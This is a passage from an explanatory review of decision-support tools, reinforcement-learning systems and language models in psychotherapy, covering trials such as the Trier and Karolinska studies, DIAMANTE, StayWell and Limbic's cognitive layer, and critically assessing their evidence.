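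The 2017 design also shows the ten most similar past patients and the therapists who treated them. A therapist who doubts the advice can ask one of these colleagues what worked, and may learn that the two patients are not very alike.

The recommendations have the same weakness as the treatment selection models trained on routine records. The records may not show why past therapists chose a strategy.

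### What the Trier trial found

*Prospective Evaluation of a Clinical Decision Support System in Psychological Therapy* (Lutz, Deisenhofer and colleagues, 2022) reports a randomised trial with 538 patient-therapist pairs at a CBT clinic. The therapist had access to the system in 335 pairs and not in the other 203. The same therapists treated patients in both groups, so the result can't be due to one group having better therapists. But a therapist could learn something from the system with one patient and use it with another in the group without access, which would make the groups more alike.

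Patients did better by an effect size of about 0.3 when their therapists followed the recommended strategy in the first ten sessions. As before, that would be about 1.8 points on the PHQ-9. But nobody randomised therapists to follow or ignore the advice, so those who followed it may have had patients who were easier to treat.

A hypothetical clinic shows how large this distortion can be. It has 100 patients with settled lives, who will improve by 8 points whether or not their therapists follow the advice, and 100 patients in crisis, who will improve by 4 either way. Therapists follow the advice with 80 of the settled patients but only 40 of those in crisis, because emergencies keep interrupting the plan. Patients whose therapists followed the advice improve by 6.7 points on average, and the rest by 5.0. The advice therefore appears to have an effect size of nearly 0.3, although it had no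 effect.

Comparing all patients whose therapists had access to the system with all those whose therapists did not avoids this problem, because the groups were assigned at random. In that comparison, Lutz and colleagues found no main effect of feedback, meaning that access to the system did not detectably improve results for the average patient. Their later accounts of the trial are more favorable. The 2023 article's summary reports the 0.3 but not the lack of a main effect, and the 2024 article describes the evaluation as successful.

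The system probably doesn't produce a medium-sized benefit across a whole clinic, but the trial doesn't rule out a small one. A simple comparison of two groups of this size would detect a true effect of 0.3 more than nine times in ten, but an effect of 0.15 only about four times in ten. If following the advice adds 0.3, and therapists with access followed it for half their patients, the average gain would be at most 0.15. It would be even smaller if therapists without access often chose the recommended strategy anyway.

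A small benefit would fit the wider research on giving therapists their patients' scores. Lutz and colleagues report in their 2023 article that the effect size in recent meta-analyses, which pool the results of many trials, is 0.14 to 0.15 for all patients and 0.17 to 0.29 for those at risk of treatment failure. An effect of 0.15 is about 0.9 points on the PHQ-9. They also describe a trial with 2,233 participants in the English programme now called NHS Talking Therapies, in which about 8% more patients improved reliably with feedback, at an extra cost of roughly £15 per case. Support tools seem to add to the benefit. The 2024 article reports effects of 0.36 to 0.53 for off-track patients whose therapists had these tools.

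These figures may be too favourable. McAleavey and colleagues caution that many of the studies were small or of low quality, and note that a Cochrane review found insufficient evidence to support feedback. In some early trials, off-track patients stayed in therapy longer when their therapists received feedback, so extra sessions may explain part of the improvement, although later studies did not consistently find that patients stayed longer. *Using Progress Feedback to Enhance Treatment Outcomes* (De Jong, Douglas and colleagues, 2024) concludes that the effects are modest but that feedback is cheap enough to be worth having.

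### The therapist's part in the result

Patients' outcomes in the Trier trial varied with their therapists' awareness of their symptoms, attitude towards feedback and confidence in using it. How useful therapists found the feedback also affected how closely a patient's outcome was linked to feedback and to the patient being off track.

One explanation is that an alert helps only when a therapist takes it seriously and knows what to do next. But therapists who like feedback may also be more conscientious in other ways, and therapists whose patients recover may come to think well of the software. An earlier study described in the 2017 protocol makes the first explanation somewhat more plausible. In that study, therapists who viewed feedback positively and responded with specific actions had the best results. Therapists who disliked feedback but took many actions in response had the worst results,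 and the researchers suspected that these actions were uncoordinated. If so, requiring every therapist to act on every alert could worsen results.

A service that buys such a system therefore also needs to train its staff. Therapists at Trier learn to use the Navigator during their clinical training, and research is part of the clinic's daily work, so other services can't assume they would get the same results. Eberhardt and colleagues describe two versions, TN-PRO for private outpatient practice and TN-HUB for research clinics and training centres. Both monitor outcomes, recommend treatments, warn of poor progress and offer support tools, but they differ in features and technical requirements. The project is non-commercial, and its developers call the planned spread to private practice exploratory. A private therapist considering TN-PRO should ask whether the comparison patients resemble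 their own.

### The Karolinska trial

Bjurner and colleagues at the Karolinska Institute in Stockholm designed a trial that deals with several of the difficulties in the Trier study. It included 401 patients with depression, social anxiety or panic disorder. They worked through ten modules of internet CBT over 12 weeks, while a therapist sent them written feedback and spent about 15 minutes a week on each patient.

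The tool predicts the patient's symptom score at the end of treatment. It classes the treatment as likely to fail if the predicted score is more than half the starting score and not below the cut-off for remission. The model is a random forest, trained on data from more than 6,000 of the clinic's past patients and finished before the trial began. It makes a new prediction every night. Symptom scores influence the prediction most, but the model also uses the number and length of messages, how often the patient logs in, how much homework they report and how long they take to fill in a questionnaire, measured in milliseconds. Its balanced accuracy, the average of sensitivity and specificity, was about 74% on past patients.

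Therapists with the tool see one of four colours. Each comes with instructions:

- Green means that treatment will probably succeed, and the therapist should spend about 10 minutes a week on the patient.
- Yellow means that the prediction is too uncertain, so treatment continues as usual. Every patient is yellow for the first two weeks and none after week six.
- Light red means that treatment will probably fail. The therapist sends a questionnaire about possible obstacles and suggests an adapted plan, or waits a week or two if no clear problem emerges and the supervisor agrees.
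- Dark red means that failure is very likely. The therapist must assess the patient by telephone as soon as possible, even if this seems unnecessary.

The therapist also sees graphs of the patient's scores, the predicted final score with its margin of error, and the patient's activity compared with that of past patients. After consulting the supervisor, the therapist can leave treatment unchanged even for a patient rated dark red, but has to record the decision.

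Therapists in the comparison group see a graph of weekly symptom scores and the platform's usual warnings, for example about suicidal thoughts or a patient who has stopped logging in, but not the colours or predictions. The trial therefore tests what the predictions and their instructions add to ordinary monitoring. Under the Trier protocol, by contrast, therapists in the control group received no feedback from the questionnaires.

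A green signal leads the therapist to spend less time on a patient, so a missed case can do more harm here than in a system that only issues warnings. Suppose treatment would fail for 500 of 1,000 patients and the tool's sensitivity is 74%, so it misses 130 of them. If it shows those 130 as green, they would get about a third less of the therapist's time than usual. Bjurner and colleagues regard this as the main risk. They tell therapists that the tool can't assess every situation and that therapists may give a green patient more time.

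Blinding is difficult in a trial like this because therapists will almost certainly notice a coloured warning. The researchers therefore let therapists in both groups believe they were in the experimental group. They told those in the comparison group that the study was testing new routines for contact with patients and more intensive supervision. They recruited mainly final-year psychology students and interns, who had little or no experience of internet CBT and were less likely to recognise ordinary treatment. The two groups had separate supervision meetings, and therapists signed an agreement not to discuss the details with outsiders or therapists in other groups. Patients knew only that the study compared two slightly different ways of organising treatment and supervision. When a red signal led to a telephone call, the therapist presented the call as a routine check-up. The people who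 assessed patients before and after treatment did not know which group each patient was in.

This is why the researchers call the trial triple-blind, though the supervisors worked with both groups and knew which was which. The researchers acknowledge that the two explanations may also have raised therapists' hopes by different amounts. The method also depends on not telling patients that a prediction may affect how much attention they get. Withholding this may be acceptable in a trial with ethical approval, but a clinic would struggle to justify it in routine care.

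The main comparison is of at-risk patients, meaning those the tool marks red at any point. The tool also runs unseen for the comparison group, so the researchers can identify patients who would have been marked red. They can then compare patients selected by nearly the same rule, regardless of whether their therapists followed the advice. This avoids the main weakness of the 0.3 result from Trier. The match is imperfect because the colours influence treatment from the third week, and a green patient who gets less attention might turn red later as a result. The researchers will also use the comparison group to measure the model's accuracy for new patients whose treatment it has not affected.

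The protocol was published in March 2025 and contains no results. Treatment had ended in July 2024, and the researchers planned to begin their analysis in February 2025. They hoped for an effect of 0.50 among at-risk patients, partly because an earlier trial of a similar approach to insomnia had found 0.59. A later meta-analysis suggested that 0.36 was more realistic for feedback with support tools. With about 100 at-risk patients in each group, a simple comparison would have about a seven in ten chance of detecting an effect of 0.36.

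## How does a system learn from patients which response to give?

The formula behind the Karolinska model's predictions stayed fixed during the trial. A reinforcement learning system instead uses a patient's results to adjust its later choices for that patient, and often for others. Researchers have tested this on small, recurring decisions, such as which text message to send today or how long this week's call should be.

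### State, action, reward and policy

*Patient-Centered Pain Care Using Artificial Intelligence and Mobile Health Tools* (Piette, Krein and colleagues, 2016) describes the plan for one such system, which supports US veterans having CBT for chronic back pain. Patients report to an automated phone line every day, and once a week the system picks the kind of session they will have next.

The state is what the system knows about a patient when it chooses a session. Here, that is recent step counts, how much the patient has practised coping skills, and how they are functioning with the pain. The action is the session it picks, which can be a long call with a therapist, a 15-minute call or a recorded message. The reward in the original plan was the step count. The policy is the rule for choosing an action based on the state, and it has little data behind it at first. After a few hundred patient-weeks,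 it might favour recorded messages for patients who walk a little more every week and long calls for those who have stopped practising.

A session can also affect later weeks. Suppose a long call teaches a patient to pace their activity instead of overdoing it on good days. Their steps drop this week and rise over the following month. Full reinforcement learning can credit the call with the later rise because it adds up expected rewards over many weeks. But it needs a lot of data. If the first session is fixed and there are three options in each of the other nine weeks, 19,683 courses of treatment are possible. A trial with a few hundred patients would leave most of them untried.

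Researchers therefore often use a simpler method called a contextual bandit, named after the problem of a gambler working out which slot machine, or one-armed bandit, pays best. It predicts a score for each action from the patient's state and compares the scores, much as a treatment selection model compares two predicted outcomes. Unlike that model, a bandit chooses again every day or every week and adjusts its predictions as the results come in.

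A bandit has the drawback of accounting only for the next reward. It would give a lower value to the call about pacing because the patient's steps fell that week. Exposure exercises for anxiety, in which patients face what they fear, may make patients feel worse for a while. If the reward is the patient's mood that same evening, a bandit could learn to stop suggesting these exercises.

### Why a system sometimes picks the option it rates lower

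A bandit receives results only for the actions it takes, so it can stop choosing a good action too early. In an invented example, a system chooses between a therapist call and an automated message, and counts the week as a success if the patient meets a walking goal. Among patients with similar details, 6 of 10 calls and 3 of 5 messages have led to success.

Before it has any results, the system treats every success rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. This assumption, called an even prior, has the same effect as adding one imaginary success and one imaginary failure to each record. The estimated success rate is therefore 7/12, or 0.58, for the call and 4/7, or 0.57, for the message.

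If the system always chose the option with the higher estimate, it would choose the call and might never learn more about messages. That could be a serious mistake, because even if messages worked 70% of the time, six of them would produce three or fewer successes in about a quarter of cases.

Thompson sampling is one way round this. For each action, the system draws a random success rate from the range consistent with the evidence, with values near the estimate more likely, and then picks the action with the higher draw. Since the system has data on fewer messages than calls, the draws for messages vary more widely. With these figures, it picks the message about 48% of the time.

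Suppose a patient fills in her questionnaire on Monday, a message to someone else fails on Tuesday, and the patient's therapist enters the same answers again on Wednesday.

| | Therapist call | Automated message |
|---|---|---|
| Monday: results so far | 6 of 10 | 3 of 5 |
| Estimated success rate | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| Chance that the system picks it | 52% | 48% |
| Wednesday: results so far | 6 of 10 | 3 of 6 |
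| Estimated success rate | 0.58 | 0.50 |
| Chance that the system picks it | 65% | 35% |

This patient is now much less likely to get a message, though nothing about her has changed. Even two runs on the same day could produce different advice, because each uses a new random draw. A supervisor who wants to know why she got a call would need a record of the estimates at that moment and of the draw.

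The plan for the veterans' system named a different algorithm, LinUCB. Algorithms of this type add a bonus for uncertainty to each response's estimate and choose the response with the highest total. If the bonus in the example were one standard deviation, the call would score 0.72 on Monday and the message 0.75, so the patient would get a message. After Tuesday's failure, the message's score would fall to 0.67 and she would get a call. This algorithm doesn't choose at random, so the change would be due entirely to one other patient's result.

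Exploration means that patients sometimes get an option the system currently rates second best, so that it can make better choices later, often for other people. Patients who join a randomised trial agree to something similar, but those in routine care may not expect it. Before they consent, someone should tell them that the software varies their treatment partly to learn, that their results will influence what others receive, and how they can speak to a therapist.

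Exploration is easiest to justify when the options look about equally good, as they do in the example. It would be hard to defend for a patient who is getting rapidly worse and needs a therapist's attention. A service can limit exploration with fixed rules, and in the veterans' plan a panel of experts would set these rules. For example, Piette and colleagues suggested recommending two long sessions if a patient's activity fell by more than 20% two weeks in a row. They also planned to start every patient with a long call. They expected the first patients to get mostly long sessions, close to standard care, so those patients would probably lose little while the system was still learning.

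### The veterans' chronic pain trial

The trial, published in *JAMA Internal Medicine* in 2022, included 278 patients from the US Department of Veterans Affairs health system. Their average age was 64, and 89% were men. The trial's plan excluded people who were suicidal or severely depressed, so the results may not apply to the patients mental health clinicians worry about most.

All patients got a manual that taught eight coping skills over ten weeks, and a walking goal 10% above their average for the previous week. The comparison group was offered a 45-minute telephone session with a therapist every week. The other patients answered questions about their steps, pain, sleep and mood in a short automated call each day. Each week the system then chose a 45-minute call, a 15-minute call or a recorded message in which the therapist commented on the patient's reports. According to Healio's *For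 chronic pain, AI-assisted therapy may be just as good as standard* (2022), 94% of the time the system had the data it needed to decide.

Under the plan, therapists received the system's list of recommendations on Monday morning and settled the week's schedule by noon. The researchers meant to check that every call stayed within 15% of the length the system had assigned. A therapist who felt that a patient needed longer than 15 minutes therefore had little freedom to extend the call.

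The trial tested whether the new programme was noninferior to the standard one, meaning not worse by more than an agreed margin. The main measure was a disability questionnaire scored from 0 to 24. Neuroscience News, which reprints the paper's abstract, gives the average difference at three months as 0.72 points in favour of the new programme, with a confidence interval from 2.06 points better to 0.62 points worse. At six months the difference was 1.24 points (0 to 2.48). Both results met the test for noninferiority.

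At six months, more patients in the new programme had a clinically meaningful improvement in disability (37% against 19%) and in pain intensity (29% against 17%). Average scores for pain intensity and for how far pain interfered with daily life did not differ significantly. The claim that the programme works about as well as standard telephone CBT therefore has stronger support than the claim that it works better.

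The researchers calculated that the programme needed 30% of the therapist time that weekly 45-minute sessions would take. Over ten weeks, that is about 135 minutes per patient instead of 450. Patients were also more likely to complete all ten weeks (82%, compared with 57% in the comparison group).

A service short of therapists has good reason to be interested in this programme, but the trial can't show that learning contributed to its success. The group with an algorithm choosing among the options was also the only one with daily automated calls, short sessions and recorded messages. Daily reporting may have kept patients walking. Short sessions may have been easier to fit into a working week, which would explain why more patients finished. Choosing each week's session at random might have worked just as well.

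A trial that *JAMA* published in August 2026 suggests that daily reports and recorded feedback can work well without any machine learning. Researchers randomly assigned 764 veterans with chronic musculoskeletal pain to CBT with a clinician or to a self-directed programme. According to MIMS's *Self-directed CBT a viable alternative to clinician-delivered CBT for chronic pain*, patients in the self-directed programme reported to an automated phone line every day, and a coach sent them recorded feedback every week. No algorithm chose the type of contact. RheumNow reports that pain interference after four months averaged 5.26 in this group and 6.23 in the clinician group, where lower is better. Patients in the clinician group had only four to 11 sessions, according to Harvard Health, so the trial compared the programme with ordinary practice and not with a full course for everyone.

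Piette and colleagues planned to look for signs of learning by comparing patients who enrolled early with those who enrolled late, since a system that learns should serve later patients better. But therapists also get better at 15-minute calls with practice, which could explain a difference between the two groups. Piette has since published the trial's reward scores and session choices, which should help others test the policy. The cleanest test would have been to add a third group whose sessions were picked at random from the same three kinds, in the same proportions.

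### Comparing learning with chance

Some trials of text messages do have such a group. *Effectiveness of a Digital Health Intervention Leveraging Reinforcement Learning* (Aguilera, Arévalo Avalos and colleagues, 2024) reports on DIAMANTE, a 24-week trial for people with diabetes and symptoms of depression. One group got only a weekly question about their mood. A second group also got daily messages about walking, with the type and time picked at random. A contextual bandit with Thompson sampling chose the third group's messages from the same bank, and its reward was the next day's step count.

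The researchers estimated that by the end, daily steps had risen by 606 (19%) in the group with the algorithm, 59 (1.6%) in the random group and 136 (3.9%) in the group without walking messages. The algorithm and random groups drew on the same messages, so the difference between them is much better evidence for learning than the pain trial.

This result still warrants some caution. The researchers analysed 168 people, well short of the planned 276, and left out anyone with fewer than 28 days of step data. The group with the algorithm started with the fewest steps, 3,197 a day compared with 3,698 in the random group, so some of its increase could be a natural return towards the average.

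The algorithm also sent its patients about 18% more messages than the random group received. It could skip messages, but it skipped the feedback message on only 6% of days and the motivational one on 9%, compared with about 20% and 24% in the random group. The algorithm may simply have learned that people walk more when they get more reminders. A service could apply that finding to everyone with a simple fixed rule, without using an algorithm that learns.

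A larger trial that also measured steps found a smaller benefit than DIAMANTE did. Lee, Hegde and colleagues (2026), in *A Personalized Exercise Assistant Using Reinforcement Learning*, enrolled 13,463 users of Fitbit activity trackers and analysed 7,711. In the first month, people whose messages were chosen by a contextual bandit increased their daily steps by 218 more than people who got random messages. In the second month, which was the main test, the difference was 147 steps and could have been due to chance. Another group, whose messages matched the obstacles to exercise they had named in an initial survey, did no better than the random group.

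StayWell comes closest to mental health care because it aimed to reduce depression and anxiety. In *Personalizing a mental health texting intervention using reinforcement learning*, Arévalo Avalos, Rosales and colleagues (2025) sent texts to 1,121 US adults for 60 days. They asked everyone to rate their mood from 1 to 9 each day. Two of the three groups also got tips based on CBT and a related therapy, such as breaking a task they were putting off into smaller steps. One of these groups got tips chosen at random, and the other got tips chosen by an algorithm that used the mood rating as its reward.

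The table shows the average improvement among the 949 people who completed the final survey. The PHQ-8 is the PHQ-9 without its question about suicidal thoughts.

| Group | Fall in PHQ-8 | Fall in GAD-7 | Mood questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tips picked by the algorithm | 3.1 | 2.9 | 74% |
| Tips picked at random | 2.5 | 2.1 | 76% |
| Mood question only | 2.7 | 2.2 | 81% |

Symptoms fell in all three groups, and the differences between the groups were small enough to be due to chance. On the PHQ-8, the algorithm group did 0.6 points better than the group given random tips, an effect size of about 0.1. If StayWell had tested only the algorithm, the researchers would have seen depression scores fall by 27% and might easily have credited the algorithm.

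Arévalo Avalos and colleagues suggest that rating one's mood every day may itself help. That is possible, but every group in StayWell received messages. People often join a mental health study when they feel particularly bad, and many would have improved anyway.

The algorithm had little data to learn from. It built a separate model for each person, with seven options (six kinds of tip, or none) and three times of day. In 60 days it could try each of the 21 combinations only about three times. People also skipped about a quarter of the mood questions. The published counts suggest that the algorithm's choices hardly differed from chance. In both groups that received tips, people got each option about eight times on average, and individual counts ranged from 1 to 18. The algorithm may have timed the tips better, but it plainly hadn't settled on one kind for most people.

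The Fitbit algorithm pooled everyone's results and retrained on them each week. Pooling gives a system far more data to learn from, but it also means that one patient's outcome can change another's advice, as in the example with calls and messages. If advice depends only on the patient's own history, the system will learn slowly, perhaps too slowly for a ten-week course of therapy.

Among people who started with a PHQ-8 score below 10, those with the algorithm did improve 1.2 points more than those with random tips. The researchers found this in one of several comparisons they made after seeing the main results, so it needs testing in a new trial before anyone relies on it. They also removed 97 people from the algorithm's group because a coding error had kept them from getting the messages it should have chosen. Removing people from only one group can upset the balance that randomisation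 creates. The error is also a reason to monitor such a system while it runs.

### What the reward counts

The algorithm in StayWell used people's mood ratings but did not use anything else they wrote. A separate program searched their replies for words such as "die" and "hurt" and alerted the researchers, who reviewed each alert within 24 hours. Of the 20 alerts, 19 were false, including one triggered by "San Diego". The true alert came from a participant who wrote about dying in reply to a tip about improving mood. A researcher checked that this person was safe and sent details of crisis lines. If the reward is a mood score, someone has to decide what else the service will monitor.

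In their plan for the pain trial, Piette and colleagues chose step counts as the reward because a pedometer measures them objectively and walking is one of the aims of CBT for pain. By the time of the trial, they had changed the reward to a weekly score that combined steps with how much pain interfered with the patient's life. When a patient walks 20% more but reports that pain now interferes with everything else, the treatment would appear to be working if steps carry most of the weight in the score, but failing if pain interference does. Healio reports that the researchers acknowledged making some design decisions with incomplete information and that other choices might have led to different results.

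Therapist time raises a harder problem. Piette and colleagues wanted the system to achieve the most improvement across all patients while using as little of the therapists' time as possible. These aims conflict whenever a longer call would help a patient more, so designers have to decide how much improvement justifies another half hour of a therapist's time.

One way to do this is to subtract a penalty for each minute of the therapist's time from the expected benefit. Suppose a system predicts that a patient will improve by 3 points with a 45-minute call, 2.5 with a 15-minute call and 2 with a recorded message that takes the therapist 5 minutes to prepare. These numbers are invented, and the pain trial may not have used such a formula.

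| Cost per minute of therapist time | 45-minute call | 15-minute call | Recorded message | System's choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3.0 | 2.5 | 2.0 | 45-minute call |
| 0.02 points | 2.1 | 2.2 | 1.9 | 15-minute call |
| 0.10 points | −1.5 | 1.0 | 1.5 | Recorded message |

The patient and the predictions are the same in every row, so the cost alone determines whether the patient talks to a therapist. A cost of 0.02 means that an hour of therapist time is worth 1.2 points of improvement, and a cost of 0.10 means that it is worth 6. Choosing the cost is a clinical value judgement, even if an engineer enters the number. More data would make the predicted benefits more accurate but could not establish which cost is right.

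There is a good case for having the system weigh therapist time against benefit to patients. Simulations before the trial suggested that the system could achieve 93% of the increase in physical activity with 44% of the therapist time. With the same staff, a service could then treat about 2.3 times as many patients and roughly double the total improvement. If half the people who need treatment are on a waiting list, most clinicians would probably accept the slightly smaller benefit per patient. The case is much weaker if managers cut staff instead, because each patient then loses some benefit and nobody on the waiting list gains.

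A therapist should know which of these trade-offs the service has made, because patients will ask why they are getting a recording this week. The honest answer may be that a call would probably help them a little more, but the service has decided to spend the time on someone else.

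## How does a language model choose what to say in therapy?

A language model can write almost anything, whereas a system that picks between a call and a recorded message has few options. Two patients with the same diagnosis and scores may therefore have quite different conversations with the model.

Suppose a patient with social anxiety types, "I skipped my friend's birthday again." The model receives this message and the rest of the conversation, then calculates how likely each word in its vocabulary is to come next. The software draws one word at random according to these probabilities and adds it to the text. The model then calculates probabilities for the following word, and so on until the reply is finished.

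A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely words. The software raises each probability to the power of 1 divided by the temperature, then rescales the results so they add up to 100%. The table uses invented probabilities to show the effect on the first word of the reply.

| First word | Where the reply probably goes | Temperature 1 | Temperature 0.8 | Temperature 0.3 |
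|---|---|---|---|---|
| What | A question about what happened | 50% | 55% | 83% |
| That | Sympathy | 30% | 29% | 15% |
| Let's | An exercise | 15% | 12% | 2% |
| Avoiding | An explanation of how avoidance feeds anxiety | 5% | 3% | Under 1% |

Each word becomes part of the text the model uses to choose the next one, so the first word can determine whether the patient gets a question or an exercise. At a temperature of 0.8, about one patient in eight would get the exercise, compared with fewer than one in 50 at 0.3. *Large Language Models as a New Tool for Therapists* (Lamm, Herbener and colleagues, 2026) used 0.8 for drafting replies to patients, while *Alignment of Large Language Model Responses With Human Therapists in Motivational Interviewing* (Teferra, Huang and colleagues, 2026) used 0.3.

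Unlike the random draw in Thompson sampling, this one does not help the system learn. If the patient objects to the exercise, the objection becomes part of the model's input and will probably change the next reply. But the model's parameters stay the same, so the next patient who skips a birthday is just as likely to get the exercise.

### The text behind a reply

Patients see only part of the text the model works from, because the supplier puts hidden instructions before the conversation. Teferra and colleagues instructed their model to act as a therapist trained in motivational interviewing, a style of conversation that helps people find their own reasons to change. Their instructions also described the method's principles and techniques and told the model to check its replies for unsafe content. Lamm and colleagues included basic facts about the patient and a summary of the treatment programme,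 because the full programme was too long for their model to process at once.

Software can also give the model notes from earlier sessions. Kai, a chatbot that researchers tested with Israeli students, remembers previous conversations, according to NEWSru.co.il's *ИИ-терапевт в кармане* ("AI therapist in your pocket"). Such notes save patients from repeating themselves, but a mistaken or outdated note can distort many later replies. For example, if a note describes a patient's partner as supportive, the model may keep suggesting that the patient talk to the partner after the couple have separated.

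What a language model says in therapy depends strongly on the conversation so far. *Move by Move* (Baldo, Pitorro and colleagues, 2026), a study for the digital health company Sword Health, tested three recent models. It sorted what therapists say into ten "moves", such as asking a question, challenging a belief, explaining how anxiety works or practising a skill. The models supplied the next turn in transcripts of human therapists' sessions, and also conducted whole sessions with simulated patients. They asked far more questions than human therapists did and neglected common CBT techniques. Their mix of moves also changed markedly in the whole sessions, where they had no human therapist's earlier turns to follow.

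A model that convincingly continues a good therapist's session may run its own session quite differently. This limits what the study by Teferra and colleagues can show, because their model always received the human therapist's previous turns. Its replies mostly suited the conversation but were much longer than the therapists'. Therapists more often asked for clarification or ended the session, while the model offered sympathy and kept the conversation going.

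Hidden instructions also control a model less than people may expect. Baldo and colleagues found that describing the ten moves in the instructions hardly changed the models' behaviour. Making the models select a named move before writing each reply cut the gap between their mix of moves and the human therapists' by about half. The researchers did not try to judge quality, and a more human mix isn't necessarily better therapy.

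### When the supplier changes the model

Suppliers change the software behind therapy apps, though a conversation can also take a new direction without any such change. *Generative AI–Enabled Therapy Support Tool for Improved Clinical Outcomes and Patient Engagement* (2025) describes Limbic Care, an app from the British company Limbic that helps patients with CBT exercises between sessions. The paper notes that the app ran on OpenAI's GPT-4 during the study, and that Limbic's researchers continuously improved the programs that monitored conversations. A patient's app could therefore behave differently in March and in May because OpenAI had released a new model, Limbic had switched models, or Limbic had revised its own programs or instructions.

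Such changes are hard to notice from replies alone. Unlike a locked treatment selection model, a language model with fixed parameters can give different replies to the same conversation because each reply involves a random draw. If the patient who skipped the birthday got a question in March and gets an exercise in May, the cause could be chance, something the patient said in between, or an update to the model.

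Separating these causes requires a record of the model version, hidden instructions, notes and temperature behind each reply. Teferra and colleagues used a dated version of OpenAI's GPT-4o mini to keep the model the same throughout their study. Lamm and colleagues ran a freely available model, Llama 3.1, on their own computers. A service that does this decides when to update the model and keeps patients' messages on its own systems.

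### Limbic's cognitive layer

Instead of relying on instructions alone, Limbic surrounds the language model with separate programs that it calls a cognitive layer. McFadyen, Habicht and colleagues (2026), in *Increasing engagement with cognitive-behavioral therapy (CBT) using generative AI*, describe how it works in Limbic Care. Several judgements come between the patient's message and the reply:

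- Does the message suggest a crisis? If so, the app directs the patient to crisis support.
- Is the patient asking for information about therapy? The app then retrieves text that clinicians have approved, so the model does not have to make up an answer.
- What state is the patient in? During guided sessions, which follow the usual course of a CBT session, machine learning programs called classifiers look for clinically relevant states in the conversation.
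- Which exercise fits that state? The layer recommends one, and the language model leads the patient through it.
- Is the model's reply safe and clinically appropriate? The layer checks it.

The layer passes its conclusions to the language model as added instructions. According to Limbic's *Our Science*, the layer can also check whether the reply followed those instructions.

For the patient who skipped the birthday, a classifier might detect avoidance, and the layer might recommend planning a small step, such as meeting the friend for coffee. The language model would then phrase this to fit the patient's story. If the classifier mistook avoidance for low mood, the model would probably introduce the wrong exercise just as fluently. The final check might not catch the error, because the reply would be safe and follow the layer's instructions.

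### Rated skill

Rollwage, Juchems and colleagues tested the layer in *A Cognitive Layer Architecture to Support Large-Language Model Performance in Psychotherapy Interactions* (*Nature Medicine*, March 2026). Limbic's staff led the study and wrote it up, and the company's chief executive, Ross Harper, is an author. According to Limbic's summary, 227 participants each had a live session with a language model alone, the same model with the layer, or a licensed CBT therapist. The models were GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and Llama 3.

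Twenty-two clinicians then read the anonymised transcripts without knowing which kind of therapist had produced them. They scored each session on the Cognitive Therapy Rating Scale, a standard measure of skill in CBT. Limbic's *Nature Medicine Study Shows AI Outperforms Therapists on Cognitive Behavioral Therapy* reports that sessions with the layer scored 43% higher on average than sessions with a language model alone, and also scored higher than sessions with human therapists. The participants' own ratings did not differ significantly between the AI and the human therapists.

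The comparison with language models alone is the more convincing result, because the layer was the main difference between the groups. The layer improved all four models, but much stronger models have since replaced GPT-4 and Llama 3 and may gain less from it.

The comparison with human therapists needs more caution. According to Emora Health's *AI Outperformed Therapists*, only six therapists took part, and every session took place by text. Six people can't represent the profession, and therapists who usually work face to face had to do without tone of voice and body language. The rating scale also gives higher scores to well-structured sessions, which the layer is designed to produce.

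Even in a fair comparison, a higher score on this scale would show only that clinicians thought the session was more skilful. A patient can have an excellent first session and still be just as depressed two months later.

*Study finds AI chatbots can conduct basic therapy sessions* (Dolan, 2026, PsyPost) describes research from Aarhus University in which 65 students had full CBT sessions with a chatbot. The chatbot's replies were highly empathetic, but it did not consistently tailor CBT techniques to the individual. A reply can feel personal because it repeats the patient's words, even if it proposes the same exercise that anyone else would have received.

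### Engagement and recovery

Limbic's researchers analysed 19,674 transcripts from 8,920 users of its app, some through a public wellbeing service in North America and others alongside treatment in NHS Talking Therapies. Over about ten weeks, 51.7% of those with the most exposure to the layer recovered, compared with 32.8% of those with less.

This is a correlation, and there are reasons to doubt that the layer caused the whole difference. The layer is most active during structured sessions and least active in casual chat, so people with high exposure chose to do more CBT. They may have been more motivated or less unwell to begin with, and some may have kept using the app because they were already getting better.

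The 2025 study of Limbic Care has the same weakness. Among 244 patients in NHS group therapy, the 150 who chose to use the app recovered more often than the 94 who used ordinary worksheets instead.

McFadyen and colleagues, most of whom also worked on the *Nature Medicine* study, avoided this problem by randomly assigning 540 US adults to use either Limbic Care or a PDF workbook for six weeks. Both covered the same CBT material. Participants had raised anxiety or depression scores, were not in therapy and had not reported being at risk of harming themselves. The researchers paid them to fill in weekly questionnaires but not to use the app or workbook.

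| Average per person | App | Workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Times opened in six weeks | 9.6 | 3.9 |
| Minutes of use in six weeks | 60.7 | 15.9 |
| Fall in GAD-7 | 2.5 | 3.1 |
| Fall in PHQ-9 | 2.7 | 2.7 |

People clearly used the app more than the workbook, though the comparison slightly overstates the difference because the researchers couldn't track the 10% of the workbook group who printed their copy. Use of both fell steeply, and by the sixth week people spent about five minutes a week in the app and half a minute in the workbook.

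Symptoms improved about equally in the two groups. Anxiety fell more with the workbook, but this does not mean that the workbook worked better, since that group started about a point higher and the rate of improvement did not differ significantly. A further analysis found that the data were about six times as likely if the groups truly improved equally as if they did not. Reports of new health problems were also similar, at 37% with the app and 38% with the workbook.

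This result makes it harder to attribute the figures of 51.7% and 32.8% to the layer. In the trial, too, people who did more guided sessions had larger falls in anxiety, but they had chosen to do more, and the app group as a whole did no better than the workbook group. Perhaps guided sessions help but too few people used them. To find out, researchers would have to randomise people to an app with or without guided sessions.

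It is also unclear whether either product reduced symptoms. An average of 16 minutes with a PDF seems unlikely to have lowered PHQ-9 scores by 2.7 points. As in StayWell, many people would probably have improved anyway. McFadyen and colleagues point out that people in both groups who used their material for longer improved faster, but people who are starting to feel better may also find it easier to keep using it.

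### Replies that a therapist reads first

In internet CBT, therapists already write to their patients, so a language model can draft the messages for the therapist to correct. Lamm and colleagues tested the quality of such drafts in a study published in August 2026. They wrote five messages from fictitious patients with functional somatic disorder, which involves persistent physical symptoms that no other diagnosis explains better. Each message received one reply from an experienced therapist and one from Llama 3.1. The researchers always used the model's first attempt.

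Fifty-four clinicians rated the replies from 1 to 5 without knowing who or what wrote them. Overall quality averaged 4.00 for the model and 3.96 for the therapists. The model scored higher on empathy (4.31 against 4.08) and slightly lower on helpfulness (3.85 against 3.93), though the helpfulness difference could be due to chance.

The clinicians' comments were more critical than their scores. They often described the model's replies as polished but generic, and some found them too sympathetic. A few replies seemed to challenge the patient too little, which could reinforce avoidance. For the patient who skipped the birthday, a warm message saying it is fine to stay at home might score well on empathy but make the social anxiety worse.

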